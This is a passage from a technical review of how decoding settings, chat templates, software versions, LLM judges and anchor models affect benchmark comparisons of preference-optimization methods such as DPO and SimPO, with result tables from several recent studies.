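Every model scored higher with greedy decoding than with sampling on GSM8K and HumanEval, and all but Mistral did on Arena-Hard. The loss from sampling varied a lot between models, which changed some rankings. On Arena-Hard, Qwen2-7B led Llama-3-8B by 0.2 points with greedy decoding and trailed it by 2.3 with sampling. On GSM8K, Qwen2-7B fell from third place to fifth. Three of the 21 pairs of models on that benchmark changed order, which gives a Kendall's tau of (18 − 3)/21, or 0.71. This was the lowest agreement among the six benchmarks for which Song and colleagues report it, compared with 0.87 on Arena-Hard and 0.92 on AlpacaEval 2.

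AlpacaEval 2 was the exception, with sampling scoring higher than greedy decoding for six of the seven models. Song and colleagues suggest that this is because its prompts are easier and of a different kind. About half ask for information, while over half of Arena-Hard's involve coding and debugging. The paper's results on WildBench, a set of real user requests sorted by type, support only part of this explanation. For Llama-3-8B and the smallest Yi model, sampling made almost no difference on creative tasks but lowered coding scores by 8.1 and 3.9 points. However, for all three models it reports, greedy decoding also scored higher on requests for information and advice, the type that makes up about half of AlpacaEval. Sampling's advantage on AlpacaEval was also small, at most 1 point for five of the six models. Scores from repeated runs of one model typically had a standard deviation of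 about 0.9, so sampling cannot be relied on to raise an AlpacaEval score.

Song and colleagues also tested six of the Llama-3-Instruct models released with the SimPO study, trained with DPO, SimPO and four other methods. On AlpacaEval and three other benchmarks, these models' scores generally varied less from run to run than the original model's, as expected of sharper models. Even so, the reversals in rank behind AlpacaEval's tau of 0.92 most likely involve these six, because the seven models in the table keep the same order on that benchmark under both settings.

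### Alignment methods that changed places

More direct evidence comes from Kim, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models*. They propose RePO, a DPO variant that scores an answer by how far it falls short of the best available one, and a simplified version, RePO-det. Their main results use greedy decoding. In an appendix they repeated the math tests with sampling at temperature 0.7 and top-p 0.95, using five sampling seeds. These are the GSM8K results for a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters:

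| Method | Greedy | Sampled, mean (standard deviation) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| RePO-det | 91.1 | 89.5 (0.6) | −1.6 |
| KTO | 90.8 | 91.7 (0.3) | +0.9 |
| TDPO | 90.7 | 88.1 (0.7) | −2.6 |
| RePO | 90.6 | 89.4 (0.2) | −1.2 |
| RPO | 90.3 | 79.4 (0.7) | −10.9 |
| IPO | 88.9 | 77.8 (1.2) | −11.0 |
| DPO | 87.9 | 87.7 (0.9) | −0.2 |

DPO comes last with greedy decoding, 2.4 points behind RPO, but with sampling it beats RPO by 8.3 points and IPO by 9.8. Sampling also puts KTO in first place, more than 2 points ahead of RePO-det, which comes first with greedy decoding. Kim and colleagues conclude that their comparisons are robust to the randomness of sampling. For this model and test, that is true of RePO against DPO, since RePO leads under both settings, but not of RePO-det against KTO.

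RPO and IPO don't show large drops on every test. On MATH, a set of harder competition problems, sampling lowered RPO's score by 2.9 points and raised IPO's by 1.2. With a 1.7-billion-parameter model, only the top three methods on GSM8K changed order, and their sampled scores were within 0.3 points of each other. The greedy results could not have been used to predict which methods would lose points under sampling, or on which tests.

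### Tests with 30 questions

Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, examined the same kind of sensitivity in models that write out long chains of working before they answer. They used math benchmarks with known correct answers, so no judge is involved. Two of these, AIME'24 and AMC'23, come from American math competitions and have only 30 and 40 questions, so one extra correct answer adds 3.3 and 2.5 points respectively.

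On AIME'24, a 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 averaged 28.7%, with a standard deviation of 4.8 points over ten sampling seeds. On a test with 500 questions, its standard deviation was 0.3 points. Varying the temperature between 0 and 1 changed scores by up to 15 points, and varying top-p changed them by up to 8. These models tended to be more accurate at higher temperatures, whereas Song and colleagues found greedy decoding better for math. A general rule such as "use greedy decoding for math" would therefore lower some models' scores.

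Scores also varied with hardware and software. The same model's AIME'24 score differed by up to 8 points across five computing clusters. Some of that difference is chance, because with ten seeds per cluster and standard deviations of 5 to 8 points, even five identical clusters would typically show a spread of about 4 to 6 points. Hochlehnert and colleagues also ran two models through two evaluation frameworks, the software that formats prompts, collects answers and checks them. They describe the differences as generally 1 to 2 points, but one model scored 26.6% in both frameworks and the other scored 22.2% in one and 17.7% in the other. That 4.5-point gap is only four of 90 answers (three runs of 30 questions), so the test is too small to show how much the framework matters.

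Several reported gains disappeared when published models were re-tested under one protocol. The Open-RS models had been reported to improve by 10 to 15 points on some benchmarks over the distilled model they were trained from. In the new tests, Open-RS1 scored 28.9% on AIME'24, against 28.7% for that starting model. DeepScaleR, which was trained from the same model, still scored clearly higher, at 37.0%.

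Swings like these are smaller on preference benchmarks. AlpacaEval 2 has 805 prompts, so the luck of individual answers averages out much better, and the typical standard deviation is only 0.9 points. The same causes still apply, because they act before anyone grades the answers. For example, Hochlehnert and colleagues found that a low limit on answer length cut off long solutions and reduced accuracy. On a chat benchmark, a low limit would penalize whichever method writes longer answers, and a judge might mark down an unfinished answer.

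### Chat templates and the doubled start token

A chat model is trained on conversations in which special tokens mark where the user's turn ends and the model's begins. The chat template adds these tokens to a prompt. If an evaluation uses a different template from the one used in training, the model receives input in an unfamiliar format. Hochlehnert and colleagues found that the instruction-tuned models they tested did worse without their chat templates.

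A template error could be mistaken for a weakness of the training method. Meng and colleagues found that most preference-optimization methods lowered GSM8K scores in at least some setups. Llama-3-Instruct fell from 68.7% to 49.8% after DPO and to 50.7% after SimPO. They list a mismatch of chat templates as one possible cause, alongside the training data and hyperparameters. Song and colleagues later plotted GSM8K scores for the same released models on an axis running from about 60 to 72%, well above those two figures, so at least part of the drop seems to come from how the test was run. The template may be responsible, but the two studies also used different evaluation software.

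A subtler error is duplicating the start-of-text token. Llama-3's input should begin with exactly one, but the template may already contain it when the tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, adds another. SimPO's developers found that an updated Llama-3 tokenizer occasionally produced two when used with vLLM, a program for running language models. They warned that this can affect evaluation results but did not say by how much. Their released Llama-3 models use the original tokenizer, and they recommend it to anyone who trains Llama-3 and evaluates it with their templates.

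This error is most harmful when it affects only one side of a comparison, for example when a researcher copies DPO's score from an older paper and runs only the new method with the updated tokenizer. Researchers can catch it by converting one finished prompt to token numbers, just before it enters the model, and counting the start tokens. They should run this one-minute check for every model in the comparison.

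### Package versions

Benchmark software also changes. The quick-start instructions in tatsu-lab's *alpaca eval*, the package page for AlpacaEval, give an install command without a version number, so two teams that follow them a few months apart may get different releases. The notes for version 0.6.2 in tatsu-lab's *Releases* include a bug fix labeled "revert to GPT4 preview 1106", the name of a specific GPT-4 Turbo model. It is unclear from the label what the bug affected or whether any scores changed, but AlpacaEval 2 uses this model as the fixed opponent, so the change is worth checking before comparing scores across releases.

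Researchers can keep software changes from affecting a comparison by pinning the version, which means installing a release by its exact number and using it for every method. To reproduce an older paper, a researcher should use the release that paper used, even if a newer one has fixed some bugs. If the paper doesn't name the release, rerunning its published baseline model will show whether the current software gives the same score.

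### One shared setting or each method's best

Most comparisons use the same decoding settings for every method. This is simple and prevents researchers from searching longer for a temperature that suits their own method. As with β, though, a shared setting can suit one method better than another. For Llama-3-Base on AlpacaEval 2, Meng and colleagues tried five temperatures from 0.1 to 0.9 with DPO, then used 0.9 for all methods. This choice probably favored DPO, if it favored any method, so it is unlikely to explain SimPO's lead. But DPO might have done even better above 0.9, the highest temperature they tried.

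The SimPO paper used greedy decoding on Arena-Hard and sampling on AlpacaEval 2. With Llama-3-Instruct, SimPO's gain was 1.2 points on Arena-Hard and 4.4 on AlpacaEval 2. Arena-Hard also has harder prompts, so the prompts, the decoding settings or both could explain the smaller gain there.

Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend tuning temperature and top-p for each model and then keeping them fixed across tasks. Like any tuning, this favors settings that scored well by chance. If five temperatures were equally good and scores had a standard deviation of 0.9 points, picking the best score would add about 1 point on average. The remedy is again to tune on development prompts and give each method the same number of tries. The SFT model needs the same search, since a lower temperature might give it part of the gain credited to alignment.

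Comparing models at one shared setting suits a company whose product already runs at that setting, such as temperature 0.7. Comparing each method at its best setting suits someone who is choosing a training method and can adjust the decoding afterward. In the GSM8K results from Kim and colleagues, RePO-det scores highest with greedy decoding and KTO scores highest with sampling. If each method uses the better of its two settings, KTO still scores highest, by 0.7 points, and DPO drops from fifth place back to last.

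For a general claim that one method is better than another, the gain at several shared temperatures is more informative than either approach alone. If the new method leads only at high temperatures, it may mostly be sharpening the model's output distribution, making it favor words that were already likely. Sharpening is unlikely to explain a lead that holds from greedy decoding to temperature 1.

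### What to fix, vary and record

Some choices have a right answer, so there is no reason to vary them. Each model should get the template from its own training, exactly one start token if it expects one, and a length limit high enough that almost no answer reaches it. All models should run on the same inference software and the same type of GPU. Baseline models should also generate new answers in this setup, because a score copied from another paper depends on that paper's template, software and temperature.

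Temperature is worth varying, and a reasonable minimum is greedy decoding, 0.7 and 1, with top-p held fixed and several sampling seeds at each nonzero temperature. With one sampled run per method and a standard deviation of 0.9 points, two equally good methods would differ by more than 2.5 points about one time in 20. Five runs per method would reduce that margin to about 1.1 points. Using five seeds at each nonzero temperature for an SFT model and two alignment methods on AlpacaEval 2 requires 33 sets of answers, or 26,565 judgments. A team with a smaller budget could use five seeds at one nonzero temperature and one at the other, which requires 21 sets and 16,905 judgments.

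The paper or its code should state the temperature, top-p, length limit and seeds for each benchmark, along with the exact template, tokenizer version, package versions and GPU type. Researchers should also report the share of answers that hit the length limit. Most important, they should publish the answers so that other teams can check them for cut-off text and formatting errors, and rescore them with another judge after the original is retired.

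## Choosing the judge

Once every model has answered the prompts, the researcher picks a language model to compare the answers and writes its instructions, which are usually short. In *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, Han and Kim (2026) told each judge that it was an impartial evaluator, then showed it a user's request and two answers labeled A and B, without naming the models that wrote them. The judge had to explain in at most three sentences which answer served the request better, then finish with a verdict of A, B or tie.

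Benchmarks ask for verdicts in different forms, which Lushtaku, Kargi and colleagues (2026) list in *JudgeArena*. The probability that AlpacaEval records comes from a single token naming the better answer, with no reasoning, while the Arena-Hard judge writes its own answer to the prompt before it rates the pair. JudgeArena itself is a tool that runs several benchmarks with any judge the user picks. It asks for a score $s$ from 0 to 10 for each answer and converts the two scores into a probability that A is better:

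$$P(\text{A is better}) = \sigma\big(0.3\,(s_A - s_B)\big)$$

Scores of 8 and 6 give 65%, and scores of 10 and 1 give 94%. A benchmark that records only the winner would count both as full wins for A, so a narrow preference would add as much to the final score as a strong one.

### Why judges see both orders

Judges tend to favor an answer because of where it appears. Liu, Liu and Cohan (2025), in *On Evaluating LLM Alignment by Evaluating LLMs as Judges*, had GPT-4o compare the answers of 15 models with each benchmark's standard opponent. GPT-4o judged each pair twice, once in each order, and named a winner without explaining its choice. Swapping the order changed the winner for 58.3% of pairs on AlpacaEval and 50.7% on Arena-Hard, compared with the 50% expected if the winners were chosen at random.

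Han and Kim's five judges were much more consistent, with results that matched across the two orders in 78.5% to 89.4% of comparisons. These judges were mostly newer models, wrote a justification first and could declare a tie. Any of these differences might explain the improvement.

The usual remedy for position bias is to count a win only when the same answer wins in both orders and to call everything else a tie. Suppose a judge picks whichever answer comes first on half the prompts, and on the other half prefers the new method 60% of the time. If the new method's answer always came first, its win rate would be 80%. With both orders, and ties counted as half a win, it is 55%. Swapping removes the unfair advantage, but it can't show which answer is better on the prompts the judge decided by position, so a 10-point edge over an even split shrinks to 5.

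### Length, style and the judge's own family

Judges still prefer long answers strongly enough to change the ranking of leading models. In AlpacaEval results reported by Liu and colleagues, Gemini 2.0 Flash has a higher raw win rate than GPT-4o (71.7 vs. 45.5) but a lower length-controlled win rate (53.9 vs. 55.4).

Arena-Hard has a similar style correction that adjusts for length and for formatting such as headings and lists. Gemini 2.0 Flash leads Claude 3.5 Sonnet by 7.5 points without the correction but trails it by 9.9 points with it. Comparing corrected and uncorrected scores measures what judges reward only indirectly.

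*Judge Reliability Harness* (Dev, Sloan and colleagues, 2026), a tool from the RAND Corporation, makes controlled changes to an answer and checks whether the judge's grade stays the same. Some changes affect only the layout, such as extra blank lines, spaces or indentation. Others reword, lengthen or shorten the answer without changing its content. On two of the three benchmarks with these tests, the four judges made most of their errors after layout changes. The samples were tiny, though. The worst result for rewording, 40% when Gemini 2.5 Pro graded student essays, came from only ten essays, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 17% to 69%.

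Han and Kim measured family preference by comparing each judge's verdicts with human votes on the same answers. For each judge, they calculated how much higher than the voters it scored its own company's models, then subtracted the same figure for other companies' models. On a scale where a win counts 1 and a tie 0.5, the difference was +0.19 for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, +0.17 for Claude Opus 5.5 and +0.13 for Claude Sonnet 5.5. But Claude Haiku 4.5 was harder on its own family (−0.14), and GPT-6 Luna, a low-cost OpenAI model, showed no clear preference for OpenAI. Luna favored Anthropic's models most, so a judge from an unrelated company isn't necessarily neutral.

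These biases matter in a comparison of alignment methods only if they affect the two methods differently. DPO and SimPO models trained from the same SFT model belong to the same family, so a judge's family preference should mostly cancel out. That preference could still affect the comparison if one method trained on answers written by models from the judge's family. Length and style biases are harder to dismiss because training methods often change the length and style of answers.

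### Re-scoring the SimPO models

Because GPT-4 Turbo had been shut down, Qu and colleagues used GPT-4.1 instead to judge the Llama-3-8B models that Meng and colleagues had released from their Base setup. They ran Arena-Hard version 0.1 and the hard prompts of version 2.0, which has a much stronger opponent, o3-mini. The table compares their results with the scores published in 2024. Where it gives two original scores, one comes from the SimPO paper's main results and the other from an appendix.

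| Model | Version 0.1, GPT-4 Turbo (original) | Version 0.1, GPT-4.1 | Version 2.0, GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimPO | 23.4 | 20.1 | 1.8 |
| IPO | 17.8 | 13.4 | 1.4 |
| R-DPO | 17.2 | 14.5 | 1.4 |
| DPO | 15.9 | 16.3 | 2.3 |
| KTO | 12.5 | 10.3 | 0.7 |
| ORPO | 10.8 | 12.4 | 1.1 |
| SLiC-HF | 6.0 or 10.3 | 7.7 | 0.5 |
| CPO | 5.8 or 11.6 | 22.4 | 7.4 |
| SFT model | 3.3 | 26.4 | 9.2 |

In 2024, every preference-optimization method beat the SFT model, but none did on either version when GPT-4.1 was the judge. Taken at face value, the new scores mean preference optimization made the model worse.

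SimPO still beats DPO on version 0.1, but its lead falls from 7.5 points to 3.8. The 95% intervals do not overlap (18.4 to 22.2 for SimPO, 14.9 to 17.9 for DPO). On version 2.0, DPO leads by half a point, which is within the noise. Nearly all the models score so low against o3-mini that the test can hardly distinguish them.

Kendall's tau between the two version 0.1 rankings is close to zero (−0.06 or 0.06, depending on which original scores are used). But seven of the nine models' scores changed by less than 5 points, and DPO's changed by 0.4. The other two models changed more, with SFT gaining 23 points and CPO gaining 11 or 17. Without these two, tau is 0.62.

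This pattern is hard to explain by a general change in the judge's preferences. GPT-4.1 might have given more weight to correctness than GPT-4 Turbo did, which would fit the higher GSM8K math scores of the SFT model (46.3%) and CPO (46.9%) compared with DPO (38.7%) and SimPO (31.5%). But ORPO and SLiC-HF scored higher still on GSM8K, and GPT-4.1 ranked them near the bottom. Length doesn't explain the pattern either, because in the original Arena-Hard runs the SFT model wrote the shortest answers of the nine models and CPO wrote the longest.

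Something other than the judge may have changed too. Qu and colleagues don't report the decoding settings for the re-scoring, or whether they applied the style correction. If they generated new answers without the original greedy decoding, or with a different chat template or length limit, the scores could have shifted. A mix-up of model files is also possible. The SFT model scored 26.4, higher than the 22.3 that the original judge gave Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Meta's own chat model. That is surprising for a model whose only post-training was supervised fine-tuning on public data. The mix-up is only a suspicion, since the two judges' scores may not be on the same scale.

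Anyone who still has the 2024 answers could settle much of this by having GPT-4.1 score them. If the SFT model's old answers also scored about 26, the cause would be the judge, and if they scored about 3, it would be the new answers. Liu and colleagues estimate that an Arena-Hard run costs roughly $20 per model, so all nine models would cost about $180.

Qu and colleagues concluded that the new scores may not be comparable with the old ones. They deserve credit for publishing the awkward table, but their reason for leaving Arena-Hard out of their main evaluation is weaker than it looks. They couldn't reuse old scores because GPT-4 Turbo had been retired, but they could have scored every method, including their own LSC-DPO, with GPT-4.1. They also kept AlpacaEval 2, which has the same retired judge, so either they scored their models before the shutdown or they used a substitute.

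Gelman and Loken's forking-paths argument applies here. If GPT-4.1 had ranked the preference-optimization methods highest, a researcher could just as reasonably have kept Arena-Hard and described the new judge as an update.

### Five judges and 4,000 human votes

Unlike the re-scoring, Han and Kim's November 2026 study has human verdicts to show which judge was closer to the truth. It used 4,000 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, each with a vote by the user who had typed the prompt. The answers came from nine systems released in 2025, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3 and Claude Opus 4. Five judges from three companies compared each pair of answers in both orders.

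Before collecting these verdicts, Han and Kim registered a prediction that judges would disagree with many individual votes but still rank the systems much as the voters did. They expected a median Kendall's tau above 0.8, but the observed median was 0.67.

In the table, Cohen's kappa measures agreement with individual votes, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The voters had a statistically significant preference in 23 pairs of systems. The last column gives the number of those pairs on which the judge also reached a significant conclusion, and how many of its conclusions matched the voters' preference.

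| Judge | Kappa | Kendall's tau | Pairs ranked differently from voters, of 36 | Matching conclusions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.30 | 0.89 | 2 | 22 of 23 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.27 | 0.89 | 2 | 22 of 23 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.22 | 0.67 | 6 | 17 of 19 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.20 | 0.67 | 6 | 15 of 17 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.05 | 0.17 | 15 | 7 of 14 |
| Majority of the five | 0.27 | 0.78 | 4 | 20 of 21 |

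A random ranking would reverse 18 of the 36 pairs on average, so Luna did only a little better than chance. But Luna ran with its reasoning turned off, while Opus and Sonnet used a little reasoning. Han and Kim can't tell whether the model or the setting caused the weak result.

A researcher without human labels might check a conclusion by repeating the comparison with a judge from another company. Han and Kim tested this with three low-cost judges, Haiku, Flash-Lite and Luna. On average, a single judge's conclusions matched the voters' 80% of the time. When two judges agreed, their shared conclusion matched 90% of the time. However, the results for individual pairs weaken this evidence for using a second judge.

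Haiku and Flash-Lite each matched the voters on 22 of 23 conclusions. They agreed with each other on all 23, so checking one against the other did not catch the conclusion where both differed from the voters. The whole gain came from pairing either of them with Luna. Half of Luna's conclusions were wrong, and requiring agreement with Haiku or Flash-Lite removed six of those seven.

Adding Luna as a check on Haiku made the results worse. Haiku alone gave 22 right conclusions and one wrong one. With Luna added, seven of the right conclusions and the wrong one remained, and the other 15 comparisons yielded no conclusion. Coverage, the share of comparisons that yield any conclusion, fell from 100% to 35%.

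Without human labels, researchers can't know whether they are in Luna's position or Haiku's. If judges frequently disagree, at least one is unreliable, but the disagreement doesn't show which one.

The study covers only nine systems, and its result about paired judges depends on Luna. Han and Kim dropped a sixth judge after seeing some of the results, for what they describe as logistical reasons. The voters were ordinary users, whose preferences may have had little to do with correctness.

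### Whether noisy verdicts average out

Many researchers accept that judges make mistakes on single prompts but trust their rankings over hundreds of prompts. This is reasonable if the mistakes are random. Suppose people would prefer method A's answers on 55% of prompts, and a judge reverses 30% of verdicts at random. A's win rate falls to 52%, so A still comes out ahead. Its lead over an even split shrinks from 5 points to 2, so detecting it takes about six times as many prompts.

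Now suppose the judge is accurate on 80% of prompts and on the rest picks the longer answer, which is always B's. A's win rate is then 44%, no matter how many prompts the researcher adds.

There is good evidence that random error can average out. Haiku's kappa was only 0.27, but it ranked 34 of 36 pairs the same way the voters did. On 22 of the 23 pairs with a clear human preference, Haiku and Flash-Lite each reproduced the voters' preference reliably with only 25 verdicts. On eight of those pairs, it took 50 or more human votes to do the same. Liu and colleagues' GPT-4o judge changed half its Arena-Hard verdicts when the order changed, but its scores for 23 models had a rank correlation of 0.91 with Chatbot Arena.

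A judge's low agreement with single votes may also be due more to the votes than to the judge. When Lushtaku and colleagues re-labeled 200 Arena prompts themselves, their kappa with the original voters was about 0.2.

The main evidence against relying on averages comes from the other judges in Han and Kim's study. Even with up to 100 verdicts per pair, Sonnet, Opus and Luna failed to settle on the voters' preference for 6, 8 and 16 of the 23 pairs, respectively. In many of these cases, the judge's win rate was on the opposite side of 50% from the voters' preference, as a systematic bias would produce.

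A high correlation with human rankings also does not by itself show that a judge can rank similar models. In Liu and colleagues' data, IFEval, a test that uses software to check whether answers follow simple formatting instructions, had a correlation of 0.92 with Chatbot Arena, slightly higher than the GPT-4o judge's. Better models tend to do better at nearly everything, so a crude test can rank 23 very different models well. Alignment papers compare versions of one model, which are much harder to rank. When Lushtaku and colleagues tested judges on 20 strong models that were closer in quality, the ordinary chat models they used as judges had rank correlations of 0.67 to 0.78. These estimates were imprecise, with a 95% interval of 0.36 to 0.91 for one of the best judges.

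Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025) raise a different objection in *When Judgment Becomes Noise*. They asked four judges to rate Arena-Hard answers on correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style, then to give an overall verdict. If the judges followed these criteria, the five ratings should largely predict the verdict. But the ratings left 26% of the variation in verdicts unexplained for GPT-4o-mini and up to about 90% for a small DeepSeek model. Ratings on most pairs of criteria also correlated above 0.93, so the judges barely distinguished, say, conciseness from correctness.

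After the benchmark's software turned the verdicts into model scores, the same ratings explained almost all the variation in those scores. Feuer and colleagues argue that the final ranking hides the confusion in the verdicts. Averaging over 500 prompts would also reduce harmless random error, so an orderly ranking doesn't necessarily indicate a problem, but it isn't evidence that the judge followed its instructions.

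A judge's errors may not cancel when it compares two alignment methods applied to the same model. The true difference between the methods is small, and their outputs often differ in length or style, the traits on which judges are biased.

### Stronger judges and repeated verdicts

Switching to a more expensive judge doesn't always improve agreement with people. In Han and Kim's study, Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 agreed with the voters less than the cheaper Haiku and Flash-Lite did. One explanation is that larger models weigh correctness more and presentation less than casual users do. If so, the larger models might be the better judges, but a researcher who wants to predict what users like should still choose the cheaper ones. The data aren't enough to tell whether this explanation is right.

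Lushtaku and colleagues found that the larger of two judges from the same model family did slightly better. Kappa was 0.12 for the 9-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 judge and 0.15 for the 122-billion-parameter one, but the intervals overlapped, and the larger judge cost about ten times as much.

Repeating a judgment helps only if the judge's verdict varies between runs. Han and Kim ran 500 comparisons three times. Flash-Lite gave the same result all three times in every case, so repeating its verdicts would have wasted money. Luna was consistent in 81% of cases. Averaging would remove some noise from the remaining 19% but leave any systematic bias in place.

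### Panels of judges

A panel seems more promising, since models from different companies might make different mistakes. Kohli (2026) tested this in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, with nine judges from seven model families. The judges had to decide, for example, whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Each of the three datasets had 1,000 items, and 100 people labeled each item, so one person's odd vote couldn't distort the reference.

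Kohli calculated how many independent judges would provide as much information as the panel:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\,\bar{\varphi}}$$

Here $k$ is the number of judges and $\bar{\varphi}$ is the average correlation between two judges' errors. If the errors were independent, $\bar{\varphi}$ would be 0 and nine judges would count as nine. On the main dataset $\bar{\varphi}$ was 0.391, so the nine judges were equivalent to 2.18 independent ones. Five judges were equivalent to 1.96, and an unlimited number with the same correlation would not exceed 2.6. On a test where judges pick the better of two answers, which is closer to alignment benchmarks, the nine were equivalent to 2.0.

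The panel's majority vote was right on 72.0% of items in the main dataset. Nine independent judges with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94%. All nine were wrong on 51 items, whereas independent errors would produce fewer than one such item on average. When all nine agreed, they were right only 91% of the time. Han and Kim cite a lower figure from Chatbot Arena's team, who found that when 12 judges all chose the same answer, it matched the user's vote in only 60.6% of cases. Noise in single votes explains some of that gap.

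A panel of judges protects against picking a bad judge, but it is not a way to outperform a good one. On the three datasets, Kohli's best single judge scored 71.8%, 84.2% and 91.2%, while the panel scored 72.0%, 77.7% and 88.7%. This comparison slightly favors the single judge, because a researcher needs the right answers to know which judge is best, and the best judge changed from Qwen3-32B on the main dataset to Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the second. The average judge scored 67.5% on the main dataset, 4.5 points below the panel. Similarly, the majority vote in Han and Kim's study did worse than the two best judges but better than the other three.

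Some methods try to give better judges more weight. Xu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth*, extend the Bradley–Terry model by giving each judge $k$ a sensitivity $\gamma_k$:

$$P(\text{judge } k \text{ prefers model } i \text{ to } j) = \sigma\big(\gamma_k\,(s_i - s_j)\big)$$

The $s$ values are the models' quality scores. If two scores differ by 1, a judge with a sensitivity of 2 prefers the better model 88% of the time, and a judge with a sensitivity of 0.2 does so 55% of the time. The method estimates the scores and sensitivities together from the judges' verdicts, without human labels. In simulations, treating judges with different sensitivities as equal produced confidence intervals that missed the true score more often as the data grew, because the intervals shrank around a biased estimate.

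This should help with a judge like Luna, whose verdicts have little relation to the others', but it can't detect a bias that most of the judges share. If four of five judges like long answers, the model will treat longer answers as better and give the fifth judge less weight. Kohli also tried using the correct labels to weight judges by accuracy, and tried a standard method for estimating error rates. These methods closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel and nine independent judges.

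### Human labels

The only direct way to check whether a judge suits the task is to compare its verdicts with human labels. Those labels should cover answers from the methods under test, since a judge that does well on general chat may do badly on, say, long answers from two versions of an 8-billion-parameter model.

A small set of comparisons is enough to identify a very bad judge. Lushtaku and colleagues' kappa estimates, based on about 2,000 comparisons, had a margin of error of about ±0.03. With 200 comparisons, the margin would be roughly ±0.1, which would distinguish Flash-Lite's kappa of 0.30 from Luna's 0.05 but not from Sonnet's 0.22. Having several people label each pair would reduce the noise in the reference labels.

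A researcher could also use human labels to correct a judge's scores. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, whom Han and Kim cite, proved in 2025 that if the judge is no more accurate than the models it evaluates, no correction method can cut the number of human labels needed by more than half. Without a judge, a close comparison may need thousands of human labels.

### Judges that stay available

Researchers will lose access to other judges besides GPT-4 Turbo. Lushtaku and colleagues point out that OpenAI is also retiring GPT-4o, the original judge of a multilingual version of Arena-Hard. A company can also change a hosted model without notice, so scores from different months may not be comparable even if the judge's name is the same.

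Researchers can avoid this with an open-weight judge, a model whose weights anyone can download and keep. Such judges seem to be good enough. In Lushtaku and colleagues' tests, the open Gemma 4 31B matched Gemini 3.1 Flash with a kappa of 0.17, and cost $0.25 per 1,000 verdicts compared with $0.47. Skywork-Critic-70B, which was trained specially for judging, did worse, with a kappa of 0.08.

JudgeArena saves the judge's prompt, settings and software versions with every run, so another team can reproduce the run, apart from small differences caused by hardware. JudgeArena uses its own prompt and scoring rule, so its scores aren't comparable with published AlpacaEval or Arena-Hard results, and a researcher who switches to it has to re-score every baseline.

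If a tool makes judges easy to swap, a researcher can easily try ten and report only the one that scores the new method highest. Lushtaku and colleagues acknowledge this risk and hope that default settings and shared records will limit it. Readers could spot an unusual configuration in those records, but they wouldn't see the nine runs that the researcher left out.

### A practical plan

To compare methods such as DPO and SimPO, a researcher could choose three judges from different families, including at least one open-weight model, before seeing any test scores. The researcher could then use a few hundred human labels on development prompts to decide whether to drop any of the three. RAND's tool, or a script that adds blank lines and indentation, can check whether layout alone changes the verdicts.

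The paper should report each remaining judge's result separately, as well as the majority vote. If SimPO wins by 6 points with one judge and loses by 2 with another, the average is a 2-point win, which hides the judges' disagreement about whether SimPO is better. The researchers can then read some of the prompts on which the judges disagree to see whether length, formatting or correctness explains the difference.

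None of this costs much compared with training. Judging 805 AlpacaEval prompts in both orders takes 1,610 verdicts per model. At the prices Lushtaku and colleagues report for Gemma 4 31B, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Gemini 3.1 Flash, scoring ten trained models with all three judges would cost about $19. The human labels would cost more, but they can be reused for every later judge if the researchers publish them with the answers.

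## Turning verdicts into one score: the opponent, length correction and averaging

Judging produces a list of wins, losses and ties. To turn that list into a single score, a researcher has to choose an opponent for every model to face, a rule for ties, how to handle response length, and how to weigh benchmarks when they disagree. All of these choices except the opponent can be made after judging, when trying alternatives takes little effort.

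### The fixed opponent

Comparing every pair among 22 models takes 231 verdicts per prompt, while comparing one fixed model, called the anchor, with each of the others takes only 21. AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard both use an anchor for this reason.

In *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection*, Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues (2026) tested how much the choice of anchor matters. They had five open-weight judges compare every pair of 22 models on the 750 prompts of Arena-Hard 2.0, and used these 866,250 comparisons to build a reference ranking for each judge. They then used each model as the anchor, ranked the models only by their results against it, and calculated Kendall's tau between each resulting ranking and both the reference ranking and the human ranking from Chatbot Arena.

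The worst anchor was the same for all five judges and on both measures: OpenAI's o3, the top-performing model of the 22.

| Judge | Tau with all-pairs ranking: best anchor | o3 as anchor | Tau with human ranking: best anchor | o3 as anchor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.957 | 0.818 | 0.581 | 0.324 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 0.948 | 0.662 | 0.590 | 0.305 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 0.957 | 0.766 | 0.495 | 0.200 |
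| Qwen3 235B | 0.965 | 0.801 | 0.505 | 0.295 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.965 | 0.818 | 0.419 | 0.257 |

With 231 pairs of models, a tau of 0.957 means that 5 pairs are in the wrong order, 0.818 means 21 and 0.662 means 39. These values come from the paper's results for individual anchors. Its summary table differs slightly, showing a loss of 0.13 to 0.19 against the all-pairs ranking and 0.18 to 0.31 against the human one. In both sets of figures, a bad anchor lowers tau about as much as a bad judge does. When the judges compared all pairs, tau with the human ranking was 0.514 for the best judge and 0.333 for the worst, a difference of 0.18.

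Very weak anchors also did badly, though less consistently. Llama 4 Maverick, which ranked near the bottom when DeepSeek-V3 was the judge, reached only 0.827 with that judge but 0.922 with GPT-OSS 120B. In a smaller AlpacaEval test with 11 models, using the old Falcon 40B as the anchor gave a tau of 0.600, while two mid-strength models gave 0.964. A preview version of GPT-4 Turbo, the kind of model that AlpacaEval 2 uses as its anchor, gave 0.782.

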